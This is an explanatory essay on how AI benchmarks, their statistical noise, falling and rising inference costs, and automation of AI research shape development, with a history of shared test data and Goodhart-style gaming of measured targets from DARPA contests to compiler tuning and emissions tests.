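# How benchmarks, falling costs and automation drive AI development

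## What benchmarks, cost curves and targets are

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The word comes from land surveying, where a bench mark was a groove that supported a levelling rod so that surveyors could measure heights from a common point. AI researchers have shared test data since about 1960. Companies now cite benchmark scores in product launches and shareholder presentations. The European Union's AI Act also gives benchmarks a role in deciding which general-purpose models pose systemic risks, as Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues note in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025).

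Developers also compete on price, meaning what a customer pays for a given quality of work from a model. Scores and prices are therefore targets as well as measurements, and developers decide what to build and when to release it partly by how they expect scores and prices to change. They also give AI systems a growing share of the work of raising scores and lowering prices.

### From an answer to a rank

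A benchmark combines a task for a system to perform, a dataset and a metric. Each example in the dataset has an input and the answer the benchmark's makers want. The metric is the rule that turns the system's answers into a number. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. Its makers wanted to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning. The task is to give short answers to word problems, and the metric is exact match, so an answer counts as correct only if it is identical to the stored one.

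In an invented question of the same kind, a school orders 15 bags of rolls with 6 rolls in each bag and sends back 4 stale ones. How many rolls does it keep? The dataset stores the answer 86. Model A works through the sum and answers 86, so the grading program records a 1. Another model doesn't subtract the stale rolls, answers 90 and gets a 0. The program repeats this for all 500 questions in the dataset and averages the results. Model A has 400 ones, so its score is 400/500, or 80.0%. That score goes into a table, which is sorted to make a leaderboard (a public ranking of systems by their scores).

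| Rank | Model | Correct out of 500 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model B | 405 | 81.0% |
| 2 | Model A | 400 | 80.0% |
| 3 | Model C | 391 | 78.2% |

Small grading decisions can change the ranking. If Model A wrote "86 rolls" where the program expected "86", a strict exact-match rule would record a 0, and five such cases would account for the whole gap to first place. In *Good Benchmarks*, Bercovich (2026) draws on experience with Terminal-Bench, a test of AI agents on command-line work, and criticizes tasks that end up testing formatting, such as those a model fails because it put a dollar sign in a number field. Bercovich's rough check is to imagine two experts who each write a grading program from the question alone. If the question is clear enough, any answer that passes one program should also pass the other.

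### What a one-point lead is worth

The 500 questions are a sample from all the similar questions that the makers could have written, and a different 500 would give a slightly different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error, the usual measure of this sampling noise, for questions that a model gets either right or wrong:

standard error = √(s × (1 − s) / n)

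The standard error of a benchmark score is √(s(1 − s) / n), where s is the score and n is the number of questions. For a score of 80% on 500 questions, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or about 1.8 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from roughly 76.5% to 83.5%.

Comparing two models is noisier still, because both scores have errors. For Model A and Model B, the errors combine to about 2.5 points, so Model B's one-point lead is less than half a standard error. Two equally able models would score at least a point apart more than half the time. Miller recommends comparing the models question by question, since an easy set of questions raises both scores. If their results have a correlation of 0.5, the error of the difference falls to about 1.8 points, which is still too large to establish a one-point lead. The benchmark would need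 around 6,000 questions for that lead to reach the usual 95% threshold, and around 12,000 without the question-by-question comparison. Questions that come in groups, such as several about one passage, provide less information than the same number of independent questions. On one reading test, Miller found that the true standard error was three times the simple estimate.

Model B is still in first place, and its developer can announce that. Miller describes a "highest number is best" habit in the field, where researchers put the top score in bold and often do not test whether the lead is real. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences and found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

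### What else a score depends on

A held-out test set consists of examples that developers keep out of training, so that the score reflects performance on new cases. The score becomes less reliable as developers reuse the test set. Moritz Hardt and Benjamin Recht explain in their textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) that a developer who tries many models on the same test set and keeps the best one will overestimate how good it is, because part of the winning score is luck.

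A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so high that it no longer separates them. This can mean that the systems have mastered the task, or that the test is too small or too coarse to show the remaining differences. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) rated 29 of 60 language-model benchmarks as highly saturated, but that count depends heavily on how they calculated standard error. To stop very large datasets from dominating, they treated a test of n questions as if it had only √n, which for 500 questions gives a standard error of about 8.5 points instead of 1.8. Under the ordinary formula, the benchmarks keep much the same order from least to most saturated, but only 18% of them stay in the same category.

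Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists the usual causes: web scraping picks up the benchmark's own files; blog posts and teaching materials repeat the questions; later training sets include similar questions; and some developers add test items on purpose.

Construct validity is how well a test measures the ability its makers say it measures. Bean and colleagues give the example of questions from an exam that bans calculators. The examiners chose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a high score is poor evidence that a model can handle larger numbers. Of the 445 benchmarks, 53% came with evidence of construct validity.

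### Two cost curves

A cost curve shows how the price of using AI changes over time. One version, price at fixed performance, tracks the lowest price at each date of any model that reaches a chosen score. This is usually what people mean when they say AI is getting cheaper. The other version tracks the price of running the best model available at each date, and people who say AI is getting more expensive are usually talking about this one.

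In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) calculated what it costs to run models on benchmarks from each model's price per token and the number of tokens it used. A token is the unit of text by which providers bill, about three quarters of an English word. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year, while the price of running the record-holding model on the same tests rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year.

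The cost of reaching a given score can fall while the cost of reaching the highest score rises. Suppose this year's best model scores 60% on a benchmark and costs $100 to run, and that tokens become ten times cheaper by next year. The same score then costs $10. But if next year's best model reaches 75% by using a hundred times as many tokens, running it costs $1,000. A laboratory that wants the record would spend ten times as much as this year, while a business that needs only the 60% model would spend a tenth as much.

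On GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, Gundlach and colleagues associate roughly half of the measured progress with higher spending on inference (running a trained model). Their curves also show the prices providers charge, which can fall when competition cuts profit margins as well as when the technology improves.

### The automation layer

An automation layer is software that takes over a step people used to do between a target and a released product. The steps include:

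1. writing or choosing the benchmark
2. proposing ideas for raising the score or cutting the cost, and picking among them
3. designing experiments and writing the code for them
4. collecting or generating training data and practice tasks
5. running the training and watching for failures
6. grading the model's outputs
7. analysing the results and tuning the model
8. building the scaffold, the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions and runs it as an agent
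9. testing and securing the product before release

AI systems already do part of this work at the leading companies. Some technical staff delegate all of their coding, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), and OpenAI reports that agents help to train, evaluate and secure its future models. In *When AI Builds AI* (2026), Toner, Beers and colleagues describe a July 2025 workshop where an employee of one such company described using internal AI tools to generate about a thousand practice environments for future models. They also report that developers use language models as judges on a massive scale, to filter training data and grade solutions. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) cites work in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would score better on benchmarks, sometimes more accurately than human experts. There is less evidence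 that AI systems monitor training runs. Much of what outsiders know about these steps comes from what companies choose to publish.

### Goodhart's law and four causal claims

Goodhart's law, named after a 1975 remark by the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure tends to become less useful once people use it as a target. A benchmark score is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what people want. A developer could raise Model A's score by training it on thousands of problems about bags of rolls, but the model might be no better at other arithmetic. Optimisation pressure is the effort and selection that go into raising a number.

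Accounts of how scores, prices and automation drive AI development combine four causal claims, and each could be true or false on its own:

1. Benchmarks steer research.
2. Optimisation pressure degrades the benchmark as a measure.
3. Falling prices speed deployment.
4. Automation strengthens all three effects.

The least disputed claim is that benchmarks steer research. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, describe an "iron rule" in machine learning, under which researchers justify a new method largely by showing that it beats the previous best score. Moritz Hardt, in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems), accepts most of the criticisms of benchmarks but still argues that competition on leaderboards has been the main way the field advances. The direction of influence is harder to establish. A benchmark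 may become popular because researchers already care about its subject, in which case it follows the research as much as it leads it.

Exposure to test material during training causes models to score higher, as Singh (2026) showed in *LeakScale*. Singh wrote 2,048 new database and Python tasks, each with four options, where the right option depended on an arbitrary fact that no model could work out. For each kind of task, Singh trained two versions of each of two models and gave each version the facts for a different half of the tasks. Versions that had seen the fact for a task scored 3.2 to 10.7 points higher than those that had not, and rewording the tasks barely reduced the gain. The experiment doesn't show how large the gain typically is for commercial models, because Singh's training data repeated each record 32 times.

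Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, examined whether contamination changes how models rank. They ranked 47 public models on the original questions of four benchmarks and again on reworded versions. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. But Singh's result shows that a model can keep its unfair advantage when the wording changes, so Xiao and Cheng's comparison with newly written questions is the safer test. It gave a correlation of 0.972. Their models are from the older generation of Llama 3 and Qwen1.5, but for those models contamination affected the ranking much less than the scores.

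A hidden test set can become unreliable even without a leak, because each published score reveals a little about the questions. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) prove how large a test set must be to stay reliable over k submissions. With a small, fixed number of criteria, the required size grows with log k; with enough criteria, it grows in the worst case with √k. Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 doubles log k but multiplies √k by ten. They also attacked copies of four language-model benchmarks with up to 32,768 submissions each. The attacker reached a first place that disappeared on fresh questions in 95% of trials when the leaderboard showed results task by task, and in 49% when it showed only new overall records. Ordinary developers do not behave like this attacker, and a study of more than a hundred competitions on the data-science site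 Kaggle found little serious harm from reuse.

Showing that falling prices speed deployment requires data on use as well as on price. Gundlach and colleagues state that inference costs limit how widely people use AI agents, but their data cover only prices and scores. Wider use can also lower prices, since heavy demand attracts rival providers who cut them. For work that only the best model can do, the relevant price has been rising.

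So far, the claim about automation rests mostly on a proposed mechanism. Software can try far more variations against a score than a team of people can, so it can optimise harder for the same measure. Bercovich saw a small example at Terminal-Bench, where some task writers used AI to answer comments from AI reviewers. Their tasks came to satisfy every item on the checklist but got worse as tests. Experts at the workshop that Toner and colleagues describe disagreed about the larger effect, with some expecting automation to accelerate AI progress and others expecting an early plateau. According to the workshop report, existing benchmarks are insufficient for measuring how far automation has gone.

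## 1960 to 2009: shared test data turns AI research into a contest

### Handwriting on punch cards

Around 1960, American telephone operators wrote the details of each long-distance call on a paper ticket, and other staff copied the tickets onto punch cards for the billing program. Bell Labs, the telephone company's research arm, asked engineer Bill Highleyman to automate the copying, and he made the project his doctoral thesis. Highleyman (2017) recalls in *Dr. Bill's Doctoral Thesis* that he built a scanner that turned each handwritten digit into a 12-by-12 grid of ones and zeros, because a punch card has twelve rows.

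Several laboratories were working on the same problem, but each tested its method on its own samples, so nobody could tell which method was best. Highleyman and a colleague, Kamentsky, collected a common set of 1,800 characters from 50 people, who each wrote the 26 letters and ten digits.

One of the methods they checked came from Bledsoe and Browning's *Pattern Recognition and Reading by Machine*. It used 75 pairs of photocells to read a character. Each photocell registered light or dark, so a pair could be in four states. The computer's memory held a 36-bit word for each state of each pair, 300 words in all, with one bit for every letter and digit. To learn an A, the program switched on the A bit in the 75 words that matched the states of the pairs. To read a new character, it looked up the 75 matching words and chose the letter or digit whose bit was on in the most words.

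Bledsoe and Browning had reported 78.4% accuracy on hand-printed characters. *AI as a Sport* (Orr and Kang, 2024) reports that their method got 19.6% right on the common data. Random guessing would have got about 3%. The two tests used different handwriting, so the lower figure doesn't show that the higher one was false. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* recounts that Bledsoe thought the new dataset was too small, and the method did need many examples because it worked by storing them.

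Bledsoe then trained the method on cards from 40 of Highleyman's writers and tested it on cards from the other ten. Orr and Kang call this probably the first documented split between training and test data. The split matters because a character from the training set has already switched on all 75 of its own bits, so the right answer always gets a perfect count. The program misread about 60% of the ten new writers' 360 characters. Highleyman also reports fitting the thesis classifier on half of the samples and testing it on the other half, so it is less clear who was first. That classifier identified 73% of digits, too few for billing, and Bell Labs ended the project.

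In 1963 Highleyman offered to mail copies of the character data to anyone who would pay for reproduction and shipping, and described the set as an "incomplete, yet interesting, available and temporary standard". Highleyman added that a formal standard ought to be better thought out. Researchers were still using the cards in 1968, when Munson, Duda and Hart noted in *Experiments with Highleyman's Data* that general statistical methods misread 42 to 60% of the characters. They cut the error to 32% by having the computer detect edges first. They also estimated how often people misread the characters and proposed that rate as the standard for machines.

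### Why DARPA wanted a number

Shared benchmarks became normal practice in machine learning only in the 1980s. Speech recognition adopted them because it was short of money. John Pierce, a Bell Labs executive who had supervised the invention of the transistor, wrote a pessimistic report on machine translation for the US National Academies in 1966. Three years later he published a much harsher letter about speech recognition. He wrote that its researchers behaved "like mad inventors or untrustworthy engineers" and that the field attracted money the way schemes for turning water into gasoline did. He also objected that teams built elaborate systems that failed for obscure reasons, and that nobody learned anything definite from the failures.

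Koch and Peterson write in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (2024) that this criticism largely eliminated interest in funding computational linguistics from 1970 to 1986. But they also describe one more attempt at speech recognition between 1972 and 1975, so Pierce's letter can't be the whole explanation.

DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, was the main American funder of AI. For decades it had made large grants to a few leading researchers and asked for little in return. A history commissioned by DARPA and cited by Koch and Peterson found that program managers in the 1980s often lacked the expertise to assess the work. They judged it partly by how nervous the speakers were and how the other grantees reacted.

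A manager who wanted to restart speech research had to persuade officials who had heard Pierce's arguments, and could show them an accuracy score that rose every year. Church and Hestness (2019) say in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation* that no other sort of program could have won funding at the time, at least in America.

### The Common Task Framework

DARPA's scheme became known as the Common Task Framework. Researchers also called it "benchmarking", a word that computer buyers already used for speed tests, or, less kindly, "bake-offs". It worked roughly like this:

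1. DARPA chose a problem of military or commercial use, such as transcribing speech, and broke it into tasks small enough to measure.
2. The teams built their systems using shared recordings.
3. The US standards agency, now called the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), supplied test recordings that the teams had not heard.
4. Each team ran its system on the test recordings, and NIST scored the results by the share of words the system got right.
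5. The winner got the grant, and every team had to share its methods.

Because the recordings were hidden and the scorer was neutral, DARPA no longer had to take researchers' word for their progress. The last rule mattered as much for the research, because it let losing teams copy what had worked and build on it in the next round.

The word score was crude because it counted every wrong word equally. One sentence in TIMIT, a speech dataset that DARPA's program funded, is "Nothing is as offensive as innocence." A system that gets only "nothing" wrong scores five words out of six, and so does a system that gets only one "as" wrong, although the first mistake destroys the meaning. TIMIT's speakers were also unrepresentative. The dataset contains about five hours of speech from 630 people, most of them Texas Instruments employees. According to the textbook chapter *Datasets*, 70% were men and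 92% were white, and early speech recognition systems had marked racial and demographic biases. A high average score could hide poor performance for underrepresented speakers.

Histories disagree about who invented the scheme. Koch and Peterson credit the idea to Allen Sears, a DARPA program manager, in 1985, and say that Charles Wayne, newly arrived from the National Security Agency, saw its potential and organised the first competition. Orr and Kang credit Wayne with introducing it, as does *Datasets*. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *More than Marketing?*, also give IBM some of the credit. The accounts that name Wayne alone rely heavily on the recollections of two speech and language researchers, Mark Liberman and Kenneth Church, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent accounts would be. Koch and Peterson's division of the credit is somewhat more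 persuasive because they interviewed DARPA and NIST officials who had introduced the evaluations.

### The speech contests of 1987 and 1988

Two systems entered the first contest, in 1987. Raj Reddy's team at Carnegie Mellon University brought a rule-based system, in which experts write down how sounds form words. The company BBN Technologies brought a hidden Markov model, which treats speech as a chain of hidden states, such as parts of sounds. The model learns from recordings how likely each state is to follow another and what each state tends to sound like. It then searches for the words most likely to have produced the speech in a new recording.

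The statistical model won narrowly, which surprised everyone involved. With only two teams competing, the result could have been a fluke or due to one team's skill rather than its method. In 1988 five more teams took part, and the hidden Markov model beat the rule-based system decisively.

Linguists who worked from theory had dismissed such models as "dumb engineering", according to John Makhoul, who helped build BBN's entries. The models contained very little linguistics. But the linguists' objections had never led to a test that both sides accepted, and the contest provided one. Koch and Peterson describe how researchers gradually stopped trying to explain language or the mind and became engineers who raised accuracy on a task that a funder had chosen. In time, a record score replaced theoretical novelty as the usual requirement for publishing at the major machine learning venues.

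This took many years, and theory did not disappear. During the 1990s researchers developed mathematical accounts of how much data a learning program needs, and journals still wanted to see how quickly a method learned as well as its final accuracy. Several families of methods competed, partly because none had a clear lead in accuracy. Koch and Peterson argue that benchmarking helped create a research monoculture, but their argument concerns the period after 2012. Still, Church, who admired Wayne's program, complained in *Emerging trends* (2017) that the literature was turning into "a giant leaderboard", with better numbers and less insight.

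### Hill climbing

DARPA's official tests came twice a year. Researchers who had objected to them were soon testing their own systems every hour, on data they had set aside for the purpose. They would change one thing, rerun the test, and keep the change if the score rose or drop it if the score fell. People in the field call this hill climbing. It is like climbing in fog by taking only steps that lead up. The walker gains height quickly but may stop on a small hill, because the way to a higher one leads down first. Researchers may likewise miss a new approach that would need several years of worse scores before it overtook the old one. Koch and Peterson similarly argue that when the record score is what counts, the safest career plan is to start from the current best system and improve it slightly.

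Some researchers disliked the new regime. One speech researcher compared it to being back in first grade, with someone telling you exactly what to do and then testing you over and over. Some sceptics repeated Pierce's joke that you can't turn water into gasoline, whatever you measure. Constant testing also meant reusing test data. Duda and Hart, who had worked on Highleyman's data, had called this "training on the testing data" in a 1973 textbook. Hidden recordings protected DARPA's official results from this problem, but not the scores teams gave themselves between rounds.

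Some laboratories joined the contests without DARPA money, and the use of shared test data also spread independently of DARPA. In 1987 David Aha, a doctoral student at the University of California, Irvine, put a collection of datasets online. Researchers quickly adopted it because it let them compare their results with earlier ones. The computer scientist Yann LeCun later used a personal website to keep an informal leaderboard for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that LeCun and colleagues had assembled from NIST data.

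### The Netflix Prize

Netflix, which then rented DVDs, ran the most famous contest of the next decade. It asked customers to rate films from one to five stars and used a program called Cinematch to predict what else they would like. Its engineers had run out of ways to improve the predictions. On October 2, 2006, Netflix offered $1 million to anyone who could beat Cinematch's accuracy by 10%.

Netflix released about 100 million ratings that 480,189 customers had given to 17,770 films. A table with a row for each customer and a column for each film would have 8.5 billion cells, and the ratings would fill just over 1% of them. Contestants had to predict missing entries. Netflix withheld about three million ratings, using half to score entries on a public leaderboard and the other half to determine the winner, so a team could not win just by tuning its entry to the leaderboard.

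The measure was root-mean-square error:

error = √(average of (predicted rating − actual rating)²)

Because the errors are squared, one prediction that is two stars off counts as much as four that are one star off. A 10% improvement would lower a system's error from 1.0 stars to 0.9.

Orr and Kang report more than 50,000 participants from 186 countries, in about 40,000 teams. *Datasets* counts 44,014 submissions from 5,169 teams. Most of the teams probably signed up but never submitted anything.

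A method called matrix factorisation became the contest's best-known result. It gives every customer and every film a short list of numbers, multiplies the two lists item by item and adds up the products. If a customer has the numbers 2 and 0.5 and a film has 1.5 and 2, the predicted rating is 3 + 1, or 4 stars. The program adjusts all the numbers until they fit the known ratings. *Datasets* traces the idea to a 1998 paper on films and a 1990 paper on search, although people often credit the prize with discovering that it works for recommendations. The contest showed, on data that everyone trusted, that matrix factorisation beat the older approach of looking for similar customers or films.

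On June 26, 2009, a team called BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos, led by researchers from AT&T, passed the 10% mark, and it later won the prize. Its entry used a neural network to combine the predictions of 104 algorithms from several groups. Combining predictions helps because different algorithms make different mistakes, which partly cancel out. The scoring rule ignored complexity, so a team lost nothing by adding another algorithm.

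Netflix never put the winning blend into service. Two of its engineers later explained, in a passage that Orr and Kang quote, that the extra accuracy did not seem to justify the engineering work. Netflix had also started streaming in 2007, which let it see what people watched, when they paused and whether they finished. Predicting what would keep them watching had become more useful than predicting their star ratings.

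Orr and Kang present this as a warning about leaderboards. The warning is fair, even though nobody had cheated and the blend did predict ratings 10% better on data that no team had seen. The target left out the cost of running the system, and over three years predicting ratings became less important to the company that had set the target.

Netflix announced a second contest in August 2009 but cancelled it. Two researchers, Narayanan and Shmatikov, had identified some of the anonymous customers by matching their ratings with public reviews on the film site IMDb, and lawsuits and a federal inquiry followed. But Kaggle, a start-up founded in 2010, went on to run hundreds of such competitions for other organisations.

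### Did benchmarking rescue the field?

Koch and Peterson argue that AI made its most dramatic progress largely because researchers let outsiders set their goals. Freiesleben and Zezulka likewise credit DARPA's framework with encouraging the shift from hand-written rules to machine learning. A rival explanation is that statistical methods need data and computing power, and both had become cheap enough by the late 1980s.

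There is good evidence for the rival explanation, that cheaper computing power drove the progress. Hidden Markov models had existed since the 1960s, and Makhoul says people dismissed them largely because computers were too slow and digital data too scarce to train them. If the computing power available at a given price doubled every 12 to 18 months, it grew between 250-fold and 4,000-fold from 1975 to 1987. Highleyman's project is also a rough test of what a benchmark can do without that growth. A quarter of a century before DARPA's contests, it had shared data, held-out examples and a classifier that learned, but it failed. Highleyman blames a lack of computer resources and reliable algorithms.

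But faster computers can't explain why the US government resumed funding speech and language research. After a decade of almost no support, the field received nearly continuous funding for three decades, and the change began when DARPA could show its sponsors a score. Data is not a fully separate explanation, since the benchmark programs paid for much of it. DARPA had the TIMIT speech dataset made, for example, because it wanted something to test on.

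The word "field" is too broad, however, because the contests revived only research on speech and language. Other parts of AI were still well funded in the early 1980s, when DARPA committed $1 billion to a computing initiative, and didn't collapse until later in the decade. Aha's collection also suggests that shared test data would have spread through machine learning without DARPA, though perhaps more slowly. And much of the case for DARPA's importance comes from people who ran its program or received its money. The evidence best supports the conclusion that the contests brought funding back to speech research and quickly showed which approach deserved it, once computers were fast enough for that approach to work.

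A contest could also mislead researchers about which approach would prove better in the long run. Neural networks lost favour in the 1990s, and *Datasets* attributes this partly to a rival method, the support vector machine, which did about as well on handwritten digits. On LeCun's leaderboard in February 1999, the best neural network had an error rate of 0.7% and the best support vector machine 0.8%. On 10,000 test images, they differed by ten errors, too few to show that either method was better. The neural networks' advantage became clear only on much larger and harder benchmarks, more than a decade later.

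## 1975 to 2015: what economics and engineering learned from measured targets

### Goodhart and the British money supply

In the early 1970s several central banks tried to control inflation through the amount of money in the economy, called the money stock. Economists had found that the money stock moved fairly regularly with incomes, prices and interest rates. If the pattern held, a central bank could steer the money stock, and through it inflation, by changing interest rates.

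In Britain the pattern broke soon after the authorities began to rely on it. Until 1971 the big banks fixed their interest rates together, and the government capped their lending. The Bank of England then ended both arrangements. Goodhart, who was an adviser at the Bank at the time, recalls in *Competition and Credit Control* (2014) that banks competing for business raised the rates they paid on deposits but kept their loans cheap, and at times a company could earn more on a deposit than it paid on a loan.

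A company that borrowed £1 million at 10% and deposited it at 10.5% made £5,000 a year. This practice was known as the merry-go-round. It also raised M3, the broad measure of money, by £1 million, because M3 counted bank deposits. Over six months in 1973, M3 grew at an annual rate of almost 30%, and bank lending exceeded the forecast by £890 million. A Treasury paper from that October attributed perhaps a third of the excess to the merry-go-round. One of the Bank of England's controls, which required banks to deposit extra money with it, made the problem worse by narrowing the gap between loan and deposit rates still further.

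Hacche's 1974 Bank research paper, *The demand for money in the United Kingdom*, fitted equations to data from 1963 to 1971 and used them to forecast the next ten quarters. The equation for M3 significantly underpredicted growth in eight of those quarters. The equation for M1, a narrower measure that left out most interest-bearing deposits, was significantly wrong in only two. Before the reform, Goodhart had recommended concentrating on M1, but M3 was already the official index.

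In 1975 Goodhart told a conference in Sydney that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once policymakers put pressure on it "for control purposes". In *Goodhart's law* (2018), he calls this a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation. He had noticed that in most countries the breakdown seemed worst for whichever measure of money the central bank had chosen as its target.

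The British episode supports this less strongly than its fame suggests. According to *The 1981 Budget*, Britain announced its M3 target only in July 1976, a year after Goodhart spoke. Hacche mainly blames the banking reform, which made deposits more attractive to hold. That reform could have broken the relationship even if no one had been targeting M3. The comparison between countries is a better test, although the oil shock and high inflation were disrupting all their economies at the time.

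### Campbell, Kerr and Strathern

The American psychologist Donald Campbell had reached a similar conclusion from studying schools, police forces and social programmes. Campbell's law, as he stated it in 1976, is that the more people use a number to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the activity it is supposed to monitor.

One of Campbell's examples comes from Texarkana, in the southern United States, where private contractors taught children who had fallen behind and earned more if their test scores rose. The contractors taught the children the answers to questions on the final test, and defended this by pointing out that the agreed goal was a higher score on that test. In a worse example, some police departments judged officers by the share of crimes solved, so a burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing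 to other burglaries, including, apparently, some he had not committed. This damaged both the statistics and the justice system. Campbell admitted that the evidence was mostly anecdotal.

In 1975, the management scholar Steven Kerr described a different mistake in *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B*. Universities hope that professors will teach well, but promote them mainly for research. Teaching can suffer even when publication lists are accurate. In *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, Boettger and Greer (1994) reply that organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals at once, so an apparently inconsistent reward may be a sensible way to pursue both.

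The version people usually quote, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. She reworded a line by the accounting scholar Keith Hoskin in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), an article on auditing British universities. Her example was the upper second, a good but not outstanding degree grade. The more everyone expects students to get one, the less it distinguishes between them. This effect is closer to what AI researchers call saturation than to cheating.

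The differences matter when a school starts paying teachers for test scores. Goodhart's remark implies that past data linking scores to later success will become a poor guide. Campbell would expect leaked answers and worse lessons. Kerr's complaint would apply even if every score were genuine, if the school wanted curiosity but rewarded scores. Strathern's sentence is the broadest of the four and, read literally, too strong, because some measures remain useful after years as targets. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) observe in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, an early attempt at a formal classification, that wide use may have made the law's meaning ambiguous.

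### How a reward drains the work it leaves out

These observations don't establish how large a reward an employer should offer. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) worked this out in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* for a worker with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. They too used teachers as an example. Supporters of bonuses for test scores expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to neglect whatever wasn't tested.

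Suppose a teacher divides the week between test skills, which the school can measure, and creative thinking, which it can't. The teacher is content to work 40 hours for a fixed salary. Beyond that, each hour is more tiring than the last, so the teacher would need £1 to work the 41st, £2 for the 42nd and so on. Pupils need both kinds of teaching, which we can represent in a simple way by multiplying the hours spent on one by the hours spent on the other.

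| Pay | Hours on test skills | Hours on creative thinking | Value to pupils |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed salary | 20 | 20 | 400 |
| Salary plus £1 per hour of test skills | 41 | 0 | 0 |
| Salary plus £10 per hour of test skills | 50 | 0 | 0 |

On a fixed salary, the teacher has no reason to favour either task and is willing to divide the time as the school asks. With a bonus, each hour spent on creative thinking forgoes an hour's bonus, so the teacher moves all 40 hours to test skills, then adds more until another hour isn't worth the money. Measured output rises from 20 to 50, but the pupils get nothing of value. Measuring test skills more accurately wouldn't help, because the problem is the task the school can't measure.

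This is an extreme case, since the teacher regards the two kinds of hour as interchangeable and the pupils get no benefit from one without the other. Holmstrom and Milgrom also give a formula for tasks that compete only partly. With simpler symbols than theirs, it is:

best bonus = (V₁ − d × V₂) / (1 + R)

V₁ is the value of one more unit of measured work, V₂ is the value of one more unit of unmeasured work, and d is the amount of unmeasured work the worker gives up for each extra unit of measured work. R increases with the noise in the measurement and with the worker's dislike of risk.

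Suppose R is zero, V₁ is £10 and V₂ is £8. If the tasks don't compete, d is zero and the best bonus is the full £10. If each extra hour of measured work displaces half an hour of the other kind, the best bonus is £6. If it displaces a whole hour and V₂ is £12, the formula gives minus £2, so the employer should discourage the measured work. If the tasks support each other, d is negative and the bonus should be more than £10, so strong incentives can be the best choice under this model.

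The argument for removing the bonus assumes that people will do some useful work without a specific reward for it, an assumption economists had often left out. If the teacher would never teach creative thinking without such a reward, removing the bonus would gain the school nothing. Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest putting the easily measured tasks in one job with strong incentives and the rest in another job with weak ones.

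Fast food provides some support for the model. Franchisees kept at least 90% of their sales after royalties and also owned the long-term value of the business. Managers of company-owned restaurants typically got no explicit bonus for sales or profit, so they had less reason to neglect things accountants can't easily value. However, people who buy a franchise may differ in other ways from people who take a salaried job.

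### Compilers that knew the test

In the 1980s, computer makers advertised their machines by how many millions of instructions they ran per second. This figure meant little when one machine's instructions did more work than another's. In 1988 several makers founded the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), which timed real programs instead. Its first suite had ten programs, and a machine's score on each was how many times faster it ran the program than a reference computer did. The overall score was the geometric mean of the ten scores, which is the tenth root of their product.

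One of the ten, matrix300, multiplied large tables of numbers and spent nearly all its time on a single line of code. Compilers, which translate programs into machine instructions, soon began reordering that line's calculations to work on blocks of the tables small enough to stay in the processor's fast memory. On one IBM workstation, this made matrix300 about nine times faster. The tenth root of nine is about 1.25, so this change alone could raise the overall score by about 25%. SPEC dropped matrix300 from its next suite, in 1992.

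Working in blocks is a good technique that benefited people who multiplied large matrices. A later change to an Intel compiler was harder to defend. In 2024 SPEC ruled that the compiler had used advance knowledge of a test program's code and data to make a change with "narrow applicability", as ServeTheHome's *Over 2000 SPEC CPU 2017 Results Flagged for Compiler Optimization* reported. SPEC stopped publishing results that relied on the change. The ruling affected more than 2,600 published results, according to TechRadar's *SPEC invalidates thousands of benchmark results*. SPEC found the problem through an internal audit, according to TechSpot's *Intel appears to have pulled a fast one on benchmark tests*.

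SPEC has also tried to limit tuning by separating "base" scores from "peak" scores. A maker must use the same compiler settings for all programs in a language to get a base score, but may tune each program separately for a peak score. SPEC (2026) still reports both scores for a server tested in February 2026.

Buyers may be better off with a test that computer makers tune for than with no test. Cliff Young, a Google chip architect writing for SIGARCH, a society of computer architects, notes that SPEC's tests and a similar set for transaction processing coincided with golden ages of progress in their fields. He thinks good shared measures probably helped, but concedes that correlation is hard to separate from cause. Young was recruiting support for a new machine learning benchmark at the time, so he had an interest in reaching that conclusion.

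### Cars in the laboratory and on the road

Car makers had a stronger reason to tune for a test, because they couldn't legally sell a car that failed it. American inspectors measured exhaust by running each model on rollers through a fixed sequence of speeds, with nobody turning the steering wheel. Volkswagen's diesel cars carried software that monitored the steering wheel, the speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. When these matched the official test, the software ran the pollution controls fully. On the road it cut them back, which saved fuel or cleaning fluid, or reduced wear on the filters.

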